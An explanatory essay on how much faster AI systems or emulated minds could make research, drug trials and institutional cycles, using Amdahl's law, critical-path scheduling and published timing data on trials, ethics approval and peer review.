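# How Far Advanced AI or Emulated Minds Could Speed Up Human-Paced Research, Business and Government

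## What is a human-paced cycle, and why might it limit fast minds?

A human-paced cycle is a repeated sequence of steps, such as a scientific study, an investment or the making of a law, whose length depends partly on how long people take to think, meet, agree, wait and learn. Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day do much of the thinking at many times human speed. This would greatly shorten a cycle that consists mostly of thinking, but even a thousandfold speedup would save little time if most of the cycle is spent waiting.

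### One cycle: a drug trial

A company with a promising drug writes a protocol, a plan that sets out who will receive the drug and what the doctors will measure. It then signs up hospitals, treats and follows the patients, analyses the results and applies to a regulator for approval. CenterWatch's *Trend of Longer Trial Timelines is Likely to Continue* gives averages that the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (Tufts CSDD) compiled for 2014–2018. Starting up a study took 145 days, running the pivotal trial (the large one on which approval rests) took 854, and the closing period around the last patient's last visit took 36. For companies outside the industry's top 50, regulatory approval took 13 months. Together, these stages take about 1,430 days, or just under four years, though this total is only a rough guide because the approval figure covers a narrower group of companies.

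Little of this time seems to be spent purely on thinking. A protocol for a Phase III trial, the last stage before approval, goes through an average of seven internal reviews according to Tufts CSDD (2021), and each review involves reading, arguing and waiting for the next meeting. *Activating clinical trials* breaks down the administrative work that precedes a trial. Contract negotiation averaged 55 days, budget negotiation 46, and each of three approvals about five. A signature doesn't take five days of thought, so the document presumably sat in an inbox for most of that time. The whole process averaged 77 days, less than the sum of its steps, so some of them must have overlapped.

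The 854 days are different because they include waiting for people to enrol and then for the drug to work or fail in their bodies. The regulator's 13 months include reading, deliberation and time in a queue, but we can't tell from the averages how much time each takes.

### Calendar time and subjective time

Calendar time is what ordinary clocks measure. Subjective time is how long a human would need to do the same amount of thinking as the mind in question. It equals calendar time multiplied by the speed-up factor, which is how many times faster than a human the mind runs. At a factor of 1,000, one calendar month holds 1,000 months of thought, or about 83 years. A month's wait for a committee therefore takes a human lifetime of subjective time, and the average pivotal trial takes more than 2,300 subjective years. Such a mind can do a full eight-hour day of human thought in 29 seconds.

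The fast mind could be an AI system or an emulated mind, or em, which is a computer copy of a particular human brain that thinks and behaves as the original would. Nobody has built an em, though the economist Robin Hanson has described an economy of them. Neither kind of mind would have to wait through the 83 years, since it could pause or turn to other work, but thinking harder would not make the month pass any sooner.

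Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) treats speeding up an agent as equivalent to slowing down its environment. The agent can reason more before each decision, but it follows that it receives less new information per hour of thought. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that minds inside a very fast computational world would notice only that the physical world had slowed down tremendously. To humans, the world would seem to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the technological change of 1925–2025 arriving on schedule while everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Human decision-makers would be in roughly that position if technology moved ten times faster while they kept their usual pace.

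Fixed time is the part of a cycle that faster thinking does not shorten under the stated rules and methods. Minimum duration is the shortest calendar time a cycle can take when every step that fast minds can speed up takes almost no time. In the drug example, if start-up, closing and regulatory review all shrank to nearly nothing while the trial itself stayed as it was, the minimum duration would be 854 days, about 40 per cent shorter than the original cycle, however fast the minds were. A different trial design may reduce the fixed time. In Tufts CSDD's figures, adaptive trials, which let researchers alter the design as results come in, go from protocol approval to a finished database 86 days faster than traditional ones.

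Throughput is the number of cycles that finish per year, not how long each one takes. An organisation that starts 20 four-year trials every year eventually finishes 20 a year. If fast minds let it start 200 a year, it will eventually finish 200 a year, but each trial will still take four years.

### Five causes of duration

Fast minds most directly reduce the delays from human thinking and talking, which arise because brains are slow and people need sleep. But how much a fast mind gains depends on who else takes part. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a review of how faster computing affects society, Sandberg (2018) observes that the slowest participant sets the speed of an interaction. Two fast minds might settle a hospital contract in seconds, but if one side is represented by a human lawyer, the negotiation will move at the lawyer's pace. Sandberg suspects that this gives fast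 systems a reason to deal mostly with one another.

Queues and schedules arise where many claimants share one committee, official or machine. They are largely a matter of choice, because somebody decides how much capacity to pay for and how often the committee meets, although with a rare instrument the limit is partly physical. Such delays can vary widely. In pivotal cancer trials of 2020–2025, the first American sites opened a median of 124 days after final approval of the protocol, while sites elsewhere took 308, according to the non-profit Friends of Cancer Research. Human biology does not differ enough between countries to explain the gap, but procedures differ, and so may the order in which companies choose to open their sites. More abundant thinking can even lengthen a queue. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory,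 writes that plausible hypotheses could multiply while particle accelerators still have finite beam time and telescopes have limited observing schedules.

The length of a waiting period set by rule is a choice. A law that gives the public 60 days to comment on a proposal could give 30 or 90. Only someone with the authority to change the rule can shorten the period, however fast the minds working under it. Often the delay has a purpose, such as giving people time to read and object. Sandberg mentions mandatory delays on stock exchanges, which hold back high-frequency trading by adding a fixed wait to trades that would otherwise happen almost instantly.

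When most people say that experiments take time, they are thinking of biological and physical processes. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives rough timescales for biology: days or weeks to grow cells or complete a reaction, months for animal experiments, and years or even decades for some studies in humans. Machinery adds delays too, because a command has to travel to the device and the device has to move. Sandberg notes that the response time of many physical systems grows in proportion to their size, so a fast controller works best with small equipment close by. These delays have physical causes, and researchers can affect them only through their choice of method, such as testing on cells instead of mice.

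The last cause is that some learning has to wait for outcomes to appear. It overlaps with the physical cause, in which people wait for a process such as a cell culture to finish. In a survival study, though, the treatment may have ended long ago, and the statisticians are waiting to see how the patients fare. Software testing can involve a similar wait. Sandberg explains that finding a program's faults takes testing time in proportion to the average interval between failures. Extra testers help, but a program that depends on users or on its surroundings can go a long while between failures however fast it runs internally. The cause is mixed because the world or human behaviour determines when outcomes appear, while people choose how much uncertainty to accept before acting. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, because detecting a small effect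 takes a huge study. A drug with a large effect would need less evidence to meet the same standard.

### Required and replaceable human steps

People do some steps in a cycle only because nothing else could do them well enough. Drafting a trial protocol and checking the trial data for errors are replaceable human steps of this sort. If software did either as well in a few minutes, the step would still serve its purpose. In a required human step, such as a patient's informed consent or a citizen's vote, a person's participation is the point. A machine might predict the patient's or citizen's choice with near-perfect accuracy, but its prediction wouldn't count as consent or a vote.

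DeBardeleben usefully draws the line by asking whether a task depends on something that inference cannot supply. Authority is one example, because it has to come from an institution. A measurement that nobody has made is another, though the obstacle there is physical. On this view, giving an AI agent control of an experiment does not transfer responsibility for the outcome.

Many steps combine replaceable and required human work. When a regulator approves a drug, the reading of the file is replaceable, but under present arrangements the decision of an answerable official is required. Knowing that a human is required doesn't settle how long the step must take. A voter can mark a ballot in a minute but may need weeks to decide. There is probably some minimum time below which a step loses its point, and Sandberg's example of drone pilots comes close to it. The pilot becomes the slowest part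 of the system as the rest gets faster, but exercising moral responsibility takes time, so a pilot who has to keep up with the machine may end up approving whatever it proposes.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei takes an economist's approach to the same problem and asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Extra intelligence may help little if something else is missing, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. The essay names five factors that limit intelligence or are needed alongside it: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. Intrinsic complexity means that some systems, such as human metabolism, are so entangled that it is very hard to isolate one part or predict the effect of an intervention.

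A constraint that is hard in the short run may loosen later, because intelligence can be used to find ways around it. Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first and less over time, though they may never disappear entirely and physical laws will not change. The table matches the five causes of duration with these factors, with examples from the essay in the right-hand column.

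| Cause of duration | Nearest limiting factor | How it could loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking and talking | Constraints from humans, where people must take part | AI designs and directs the experiments |
| Queues and schedules | Constraints from humans; speed of the outside world | An accelerated approval track for drugs that work very well |
| Waiting periods set by rule | Constraints from humans | New jurisdictions with less bureaucracy around trials |
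| Biological and physical processes | Speed of the outside world; physical laws | Tests on cells in a dish take the place of tests on live animals |
| Learning that needs outcomes to appear | Data; intrinsic complexity | Better models predict a drug's effect in people, so that fewer rounds of trials suffice |

The match is inexact in two places. First, intrinsic complexity causes delay indirectly, by adding rounds of trial and error that each involve waiting. Second, "constraints from humans" covers three causes that need different remedies. For example, adding a second committee can halve a queue but doesn't shorten a statutory comment period.

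### The dispute over what these durations imply

Amodei concludes that biology could still advance about ten times faster than it does now. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, replies that human imperfections and existing institutions and laws will slow progress more than Amodei expects. His two-sentence reply gives no estimate.

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a 2025 conversation between Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Developers must wait for that experience to accumulate, and many people are reluctant to serve as test subjects in the meantime. He therefore expects AI's effects on the wider world to spread over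 decades.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the order of discovery sets the limit, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before, and no amount of AI capability changes that. This order seems to be a weaker limit than the paper claims. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would still finish a series of thoughts in a thousandth of the time, even if they must come in order. The order becomes a serious limit when each step also requires waiting for an experiment or a person.

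Several commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Machines of Loving Grace* doubt that the limits will hold. One asks how anybody could be confident that there is no way around them, when AI might put more intellectual labour into a problem than civilisation has put into any topic. This commenter shifts the burden of proof but doesn't suggest a way around the limits. Another suggests human-like robots, and guesses that they would speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for slow experiments and scarce physical capital, but still considers a century of technological progress within a decade more likely than not. It expects mathematics and computer science to advance faster than drug development, and human decision-making to struggle to keep up.

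People disagree partly because they have different dates in mind. Cotra accepts that AI will take a long time to replace every job, because the most conservative adopters in fields like medicine and law set that date. She is asking when the first explosive consequences will appear anywhere, and she worries that AI companies will use their systems for AI research first, where few outsiders would see the change coming. Narayanan agrees that some evidence would count against his view, such as a laboratory developing a real-world skill like driving or wedding planning with little or no practice outside the lab. Such a success would greatly shorten the time spent learning from outcomes, but it wouldn't shorten a public comment period.

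## How much does a cycle shorten when only some of its steps speed up?

Suppose a research cycle takes 24 months. People spend 15 of them thinking, writing and negotiating, and 9 waiting for an experiment to run. The numbers are invented, but they are enough to show the arithmetic. Fast minds can shorten the 15 months, which are therefore compressible time, while the 9 months are fixed time. If every compressible step runs ten times faster, it takes a tenth as long, and the fixed steps take as long as before:

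new duration = (compressible time / speed-up factor) + fixed time

If the steps that can speed up run 10 times as fast, their 15 months shrink to 1.5 and the whole cycle takes 10.5 months. At 100 times as fast, the cycle takes 9.15 months, and at a million times it takes slightly more than 9, because the remaining steps still take 9 months.

Most of the gain comes from the first increases in speed. Doubling the speed of thought saves 7.5 months, half of what any speed could save. Going from 10 times to 100 times human speed saves only another 1.35 months, as much as cutting the experiment from 9 months to 7.65. Once the minds are ten times faster, the length of the experiment matters much more than any further increase in their speed.

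In practice the compressible steps won't all speed up equally, so each needs its own factor. Suppose talks with an outside partner take up 3 of the 15 months, and run only twice as fast because the partner's staff still decide for themselves. Even if the other 12 months speed up by a factor of 100, the cycle takes 0.12 + 1.5 + 9 = 10.62 months, slightly longer than the 10.5 months it would take if all 15 sped up by a factor of 10.

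### Amdahl's law

Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the overall speed-up. If f is the fixed share of the original time and s is the speed-up factor for the rest, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the overall speed-up approaches 1/f but never exceeds it. In the example, f is 9/24 (37.5 per cent), so the limit is about 2.67.

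Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and a study of biomedical research discussed in the next section uses the same formula. Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, made the argument without a formula in his 1967 paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. He was arguing against people who expected large speed gains from connecting many processors. About 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary computing work went on organising data, which seemed to have to be done in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve this share, but Amdahl thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it by two thirds. This overhead alone would therefore limit the speedup to between five and seven times, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

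The table gives the overall speed-up for several fixed shares.

| Fixed share of original time | Factor 10 | Factor 100 | Factor 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 37.5% | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

If half of a cycle is waiting, minds that run 1,000 times faster than people shorten it only slightly more than minds that run 10 times faster. The difference is large when 99 per cent of the cycle is thought, so for those cycles it is worth asking how fast AI systems think.

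### How fast AI systems think

Amodei assumes that powerful AI will take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this on the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models tend to run more slowly, while newer chips tend to run them faster, and he wrote that these effects had so far roughly cancelled out.

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a comparison of language models, measured output in late October 2026 at 79 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 83 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Google and Anthropic models were at or near the top of its ranking. Tokens are words or parts of words, averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so 80 tokens per second is about 3,600 words a minute. If a person speaks at 150 words a minute and types at 40,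 the models produce text about 24 times as fast as a speaker and 90 times as fast as a typist. They write a 500-word page in seven or eight seconds. Amodei's range still looks reasonable for producing text, although the human rates are rough and different ones would change these ratios.

A model that writes ten times as fast as a person but needs ten times as many words to reach a conclusion solves the problem no sooner. At its highest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 took 644 seconds, nearly eleven minutes, to produce the first token of its answer, presumably because it was reasoning. At its lowest setting it took under five seconds, but its score on Artificial Analysis's index of ability fell from 58 to 35. Eleven minutes could be a speedup of 5 times or 500 times, depending on how long a capable person would need for the same problem, and Artificial Analysis gives no human times.

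The speeds also change quickly. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* listed GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second, about a third slower than in late October. K2 Horizon is much faster, at 681 tokens per second, but scores only 18 on the index, against 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon. The fastest model on the list, Celeris-1, reaches 1,663 tokens per second and has no score. A speedup of more than 100 times is therefore already possible for text, though so far only with much less capable models. Emulated minds might run faster still, as a later section discusses.

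### Faster minds and more minds

A hundredfold increase in thinking could come from one mind that runs 100 times faster or from 100 copies that run at human speed. The fast mind can shorten a cycle more, because it speeds up even a chain of reasoning in which every thought depends on the last, which the copies can't divide among themselves. Suppose that 10 of the 15 compressible months are work that many people could share, such as reading papers, and the other 5 are such a chain. The copies would finish the shared work in 0.1 months but still need 5 months for the chain, so with the 9 fixed months the cycle would take 14.1 months. The fast mind would finish all 15 months of work in 0.15 months, so the cycle would take 9.15 months.

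This is also why Amdahl's law requires care when applied outside computing. Its serial part is the work that adding processors cannot speed up, but a faster processor can still shorten it. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku puzzles. In an easy puzzle, different solvers can fill in many of the blanks at the same time, but in a hard one each blank depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard one, yet extra processors speed up only the easy ones. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that predicting physical systems, making decisions in sequence and answering mathematical questions are, in general, like the hard puzzle. Their hypothesis rests on an unproven conjecture in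 complexity theory that most experts believe. They also concede that a parallel method may handle most practical cases, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to expect that extra copies will sometimes fail to replace speed, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

Human organisations have long faced the same problem. Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on managing software projects, points out that pregnancy takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. Even where people can divide the work, they must talk to one another. If everybody has to coordinate with everybody else, the effort grows with the number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for a team of n people, so four people need six times as much coordination as two. New people also need training. Brooks imagines three programmers with a four-month job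 who reach their first monthly milestone a month late. The manager adds two more, an experienced programmer spends a month training them, and at the end of the third month the project is as late as it would have been without them. Brooks's law states that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he admits this is an outrageous oversimplification.

Adding AI copies to a project would avoid some of the delays of adding people. A developer could copy an instance that already knows the project, so no one would have to stop work to train newcomers. The copies could also exchange messages quickly. But a thousand copies form 499,500 pairs, so they would need to divide the work in a way that lets most pairs avoid communicating. Even with these advantages, adding copies would not shorten a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

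### The critical path

In the 24-month example, each step starts only when the previous one ends. Real projects overlap their steps, so the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, determines how long the project takes. Kelley of Remington Rand and Walker of DuPont developed the critical-path method in the late 1950s. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) presents it as a way to describe how a project's many tasks depend on one another.

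A hypothetical laboratory needs both a new instrument and a permit before it can start a six-month test. Engineers take four months to design the instrument and five to build it. The permit takes seven months, and the laboratory applies for it on the first day. The instrument takes longer than the permit, so the project takes 9 + 6 = 15 months. If AI designs the instrument ten times faster, the instrument is ready after 5.4 months, but the permit still takes seven, so the project takes 7 + 6 = 13 months. The speedup cuts 3.6 months from the design but only 2 from the project, because the permit is now the critical path, and even an instant design would save no more time.

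Project managers face this whenever they pay to shorten a task. The management paper *Linear programming* explains that the money is wasted if the task is off the critical path, and that a large enough cut to a task on the path can make another path critical. Applying the duration formula to such a project therefore requires recalculating each path at the new speeds and taking the longest. Adding up all the fixed time would give too high a minimum, since the 18 months of building, permitting and testing overlap and fit into 13.

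### Parallel cycles and dependent cycles

Independent cycles can also overlap, as with the drug trials, which produces more results in a given time but doesn't make any single result arrive sooner. If each cycle needs the result of the one before, five 24-month cycles take ten years. If the steps that can speed up run 100 times faster, the five cycles take 5 × 9.15 months, or nearly four years. No further increase in speed can bring the total below 45 months.

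Amodei's forecast for biology depends on this difference. He believes that many, perhaps most, of the important discoveries are independent of one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, although both would average at least 100 times the usual rate. Experiments and new equipment take time and need several rounds of improvement, and few rounds fit into one year. More fit into five to ten years, and the rest of the gain can come from doing many things at once.

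The best-known reply to Amdahl also depends on doing more in the same time. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reports three programs at Sandia National Laboratories in which 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the work was serial. On a machine with 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula would limit their speed-up to somewhere between about 110 and 200. The measured speed-ups were 1,016 to 1,021, because the researchers had given the larger machine a larger problem, such as one with a finer grid or more time steps. This increased the parallel work in proportion to the number of processors and left the serial work about the same. The speed-up is measured against the time a single processor would have needed for the larger problem. Gustafson argues that people usually use computers this way, deciding how long they are willing to wait and doing as much as they can in that time.

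An organisation could treat its 24-month cycle similarly. If it still spent 15 months on thinking, but thought 100 times as fast, it would get 1,500 months of thought. People at today's speed would need 1,509 months, or nearly 126 years, to complete the same cycle, so the scaled speed-up is about 63 instead of 2.6. But the result would still take 24 months to arrive, which doesn't help a patient waiting for it. The extra thought also has to improve the result. A finer grid makes a simulation more accurate, but the thousandth month of planning a single experiment may add almost nothing to the first hundred.

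### Better judgement means fewer attempts

Extra thought could lead to a better choice of experiment. Most projects need several attempts, and the time to success depends on how many fail. Suppose attempts run one after another, and each takes a fixed time F and has the same probability p of success. Every project makes a first attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves the project where it started. The expected number of attempts N therefore satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p, so the expected time to success is F/p.

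Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the expected time from 10F to 2F. If thinking time is close to zero, a project with nine-month experiments then takes 18 months instead of 90, although each experiment is as long as before. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up of one cycle with a given list of steps, but a project can beat that limit by needing fewer cycles. With people at today's speed and a success chance of 0.1, a project with a 24-month cycle takes an expected 240 months to succeed. With minds 100 times faster and a success chance of 0.5, it takes an expected 18.3 months, a speed-up of about 13 times.

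Amodei mentions in a footnote that AI could raise p by designing better experiments and learning more from a first round, so that the second focuses on the key questions. How far this could raise p is an empirical question that requires evidence beyond the formula. Better judgement alone can produce a gain of at most 1/p, using the starting value of p, which is tenfold here, because even a mind that always chose correctly would have to run the experiment once. Where the outcome depends on facts that nobody can deduce from existing knowledge, p may stay low however long the mind thinks beforehand.

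Money can partly substitute for good judgement. A laboratory that runs ten independent attempts at once, each with a 0.1 chance of success, has a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds in the first round. Its expected time is about 1.5F, compared with 2F from good judgement, but it pays for about 15 attempts instead of 2. It also cannot learn from one attempt before designing the next. If the laboratory instead runs attempts one at a time and can recognise failures a third of the way through, the expected time at p = 0.1 falls from 10F to 4F, since nine failures take 3F and the success takes F.

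### The novelty bottleneck

We have assumed so far that the compressible steps run at the speed of the fast mind. But if people must keep directing that mind, some of those steps will run at human speed. Jacky Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* models this case. It starts from a common experience among programmers who use AI agents: the agents make them faster, but a job twice as large still takes them about twice the effort.

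The model treats a task as a long series of decisions. Some are novel, meaning that the AI agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. People also spend effort on checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces. Human effort is then:

human effort = (novel share + checking + correction + division) × number of decisions

This assumes that the decisions in a task are roughly independent of one another; that each is either novel or routine, with a constant share of novel ones; that people have to inspect the output to verify it; that they know what they want before the work starts; and that the agent doesn't learn during the task. Human effort therefore grows in proportion to the size of the task, a step Liang calls "essentially bookkeeping". A better agent reduces the effort per decision, but unless it can take over the task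 completely, a task twice as large still needs twice the human effort.

The simulations in *The Novelty Bottleneck* draw decisions at random, label a set share of them as novel, and assign a set amount of human effort to each specification, check and correction. They cover tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions. Human effort was almost exactly proportional to task size in all four set-ups. When 30 per cent of decisions were novel, a more capable agent reduced effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units. The proportional growth was almost guaranteed, because the program assigns a fixed average effort to each decision. The simulations therefore aren't evidence that real work behaves this way, and Liang says they don't "prove" the model.

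The real-world evidence is suggestive at best. Liang cites a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, in which 16 experienced developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks in their own code when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Liang suggests this happened because the tasks were novel to the agents, but the paper doesn't measure novelty separately, so the result fits the model without testing it. The tools have also improved greatly since then. A proper test would track how human effort changes as tasks grow and agents improve. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if agents learn during a task, because they would then need less and less instruction. The assumption that decisions are independent also looks weak, because one instruction to use metric units can settle thousands of later choices. The model therefore probably overstates how much people must specify.

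The more reliable each step of a job is, the less often people must step in. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a job of 100 steps succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. To keep each stretch of work at least 80 per cent reliable, a person would have to check after every 4 steps at 95 per cent reliability per step, every 22 at 99 per cent and every 223 at 99.9 per cent. If each check takes a day, the checks in a 1,000-step project would take about 250 days at 95 per cent reliability, 45 at 99 per cent and 4 at 99.9 per cent. The formula in *The Novelty Bottleneck* likewise gives about ten times fewer checks each time the error rate falls tenfold, although the paper describes the improvement as only logarithmic.

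Liang uses the model to explain Amodei's tenfold estimate for biology. If 90 per cent of scientific work is routine and 10 per cent is a series of new insights, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to ten times. But the 10 per cent is an assumption, and Amodei's own reasons for the estimate concern experiments and equipment. Liang also accepts that a system that thinks 100 times faster could get through a year of such insights in a few days, so the insights are a bottleneck only as long as people supply them. Many of the decisions people make are human steps that can be replaced, and the model doesn't cover systems that pursue their own goals.

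### Changing the list of steps

The duration formula applies to a fixed list of steps, but people can redesign a cycle. If better use of earlier data made 4 of the 9 months of experiment unnecessary, the invented cycle would take 5.15 months with its other steps sped up by a factor of 100. That is 4.7 times faster than the original cycle, whose steps allowed a speedup of at most 2.67 times. Amdahl acknowledged that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, though he thought it difficult to foresee how they would overcome the next.

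A cycle can also gain steps. If fast minds produced far more proposals than before, an organisation might set up a committee to screen them. A two-month screening step would add more time to the 24-month cycle than speeding up the minds from 10 to 100 times human speed would save.

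## How far can medical and laboratory research be compressed?

Biomedical researchers spend long stretches thinking, but they also work with cells, animals and patients that change at their own pace. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) applied the duration formula to a whole biomedical research project in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They divide research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the result, and count only running the experiment as physical. The other eight consist mostly of thinking, writing and dealing with other people.

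### From fast tasks to a fast project

One paper collected 20 speed-up factors from 16 publications to estimate how much AI could speed up each kind of work. Some of the largest came from desk work. One AI system took eight minutes to write a Wikipedia-style article, which human editors say takes them 10 to 40 hours. Laboratory gains were generally smaller. For example, one robotic system made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120.

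Some of the larger speedups reported for laboratories are gains in throughput. A robotic chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a person who needs half a day for each. But it handled 16 samples at once and worked around the clock. If the batches ran one after another, each took about four and a half hours, so a single result arrived no sooner than by hand.

The reported factors form two clusters, one below 3 and the other above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones. Hebenstreit and colleagues therefore assume a factor of 2 for today's systems in both kinds of work. For future systems that need little or no supervision, they assume 100 for cognitive work and 25 for physical work. They then apply these factors to an invented 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory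 months are biological time, such as waiting for cells to grow, which nothing shortens:

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

The table gives the project's length in months for each combination of factors.

| | Laboratory work as today | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work as today | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
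| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Fast thinking alone makes the project three times faster, and the tenfold gain also requires fast robots. Biology's share of the project time rises from 8 per cent to 83 per cent when the project is shortened, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that biology takes three months. If it took nine months in the same project, the same speedups would cut the total to 9.4 months, a gain of less than four times.

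Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. These projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the invented project, and 73 per cent of that time went on cognitive work. All seven who answered the question on experiment design thought a 100-fold speed-up was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same for generating hypotheses, and seven thought a 25-fold speed-up was too high for running the experiments. They were more open to large speed-ups in paperwork, but only four of seven found the proposed speed-up plausible for ethics approval, and three of eight for publication. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools was at least a moderate limit.

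Eight people are too few to settle the question, and all had published in leading journals. They also saw a table of published speed-ups before answering, which may have raised their estimates. Published speed-ups can themselves mislead, because a system that finishes one task in minutes may save little time on a whole project. In one protein-engineering project, an automated laboratory took six months to do work that usually takes six to twelve, partly because of shipping delays. The researchers thought continuous operation could cut this to one or two weeks, but nobody had shown that it could.

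### Queues and judgement in ethics and peer review

Finishing the project in 3.6 months depends on ethics approval and peer review also becoming 100 times faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average and that peer review took 17 weeks in one study, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round.

The ethics figures come from a single study of head injuries, which sent the same protocol to committees across Europe. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, found that approval took a median of 50 days where a local committee decided and 138 days where a central one did. The overall median was 114 days, and individual centres waited from 1 to 535 days. Differences in the protocol's difficulty can't explain that range, since it was the same everywhere. Centres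 waited a median of 189 days in countries that required a full local review after the central one, and 98 days where one central approval covered the whole country.

No committee rejected the study, but several asked about consent, brain scans, blood samples or privacy, so the reviews may still have improved the protection of patients. Timmers and colleagues don't report how many hours the committees spent deliberating, so we can't tell exactly how much of the 114 days was deliberation and how much was waiting. The one-day approvals in Serbia and Romania suggest that deliberation can be short, unless those committees looked less closely.

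Peer review allows a better estimate. Six hours of reviewing is less than 1 per cent of the 680 working hours in 17 weeks (at 40 a week), and two rounds would be less than 2 per cent. In *Duration and quality of the peer review process*, Huisman and Smits (2017) explain that papers wait untouched with reviewers and editors, who mostly do this work on top of other jobs. A reviewer who starts at once could save weeks even at human reading speed, while one who reads 100 times faster but starts on the same day as now would save about six hours.

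Paying reviewers can also reduce some of the delay. Huisman and Smits cite a study in which it cut the median time to a first response from 90 days to 70. But authors don't expect an immediate answer. *How Long Is Too Long in Contemporary Peer Review?* reports a survey of conservation biologists in which respondents put the typical wait at 14.4 weeks and the optimal wait at 6.4.

If ethics approval still took 50 days and peer review 17 weeks, the hypothetical project would take about nine months instead of 3.6. If ethics approval took 138 days, the project would take about 12 months. Researchers can post a paper online and start their next project during peer review, but they cannot begin a study of patients until the ethics committee approves it.

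### A drug's passage through the trial phases

Human trials have more fixed time than most laboratory work. Phase 1 tests a drug's safety in a small group. Phase 2 looks for the right dose and for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in a large group, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. The table gives times in months for an invented cancer drug in all three phases, with dosing and follow-up counted from the day the last patient joins.

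| Step | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Total | With fast minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 6 | 9 | 18 | 33 | 16.5 |
| Dosing | 3 | 6 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Follow-up | 3 | 6 | 24 | 33 | 33 |
| Analysis and planning | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 | almost 0 |
| Regulatory review | – | – | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 27 | 63 | 108 | 66.5 |

Fast minds would cut this programme from nine years to about five and a half. Analysis and planning shrink the most. The FDA, the American drug regulator, notes that development generally pauses between phases, and much of that pause is paperwork. Recruitment is harder to shorten. Software can search medical records for suitable patients in seconds, but people still have to fall ill, come to a hospital and agree to take part. An expert quoted by Hebenstreit and colleagues remarked that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. The table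 is based on the assumption that better searching halves recruitment time, which may be too generous for a rare disease.

Dosing and follow-up together take 48 months, however fast the researchers think. A trial that measures how many patients are alive five years after treatment must follow them for five years. Enrolling more patients doesn't shorten the wait, because following 10,000 people for one year provides no information about anyone's fifth year. If recruitment takes two years, the complete five-year result arrives seven years after the first patient joins. A trial can stop early when one group does much better than the other, but its results then cover only the first year or two.

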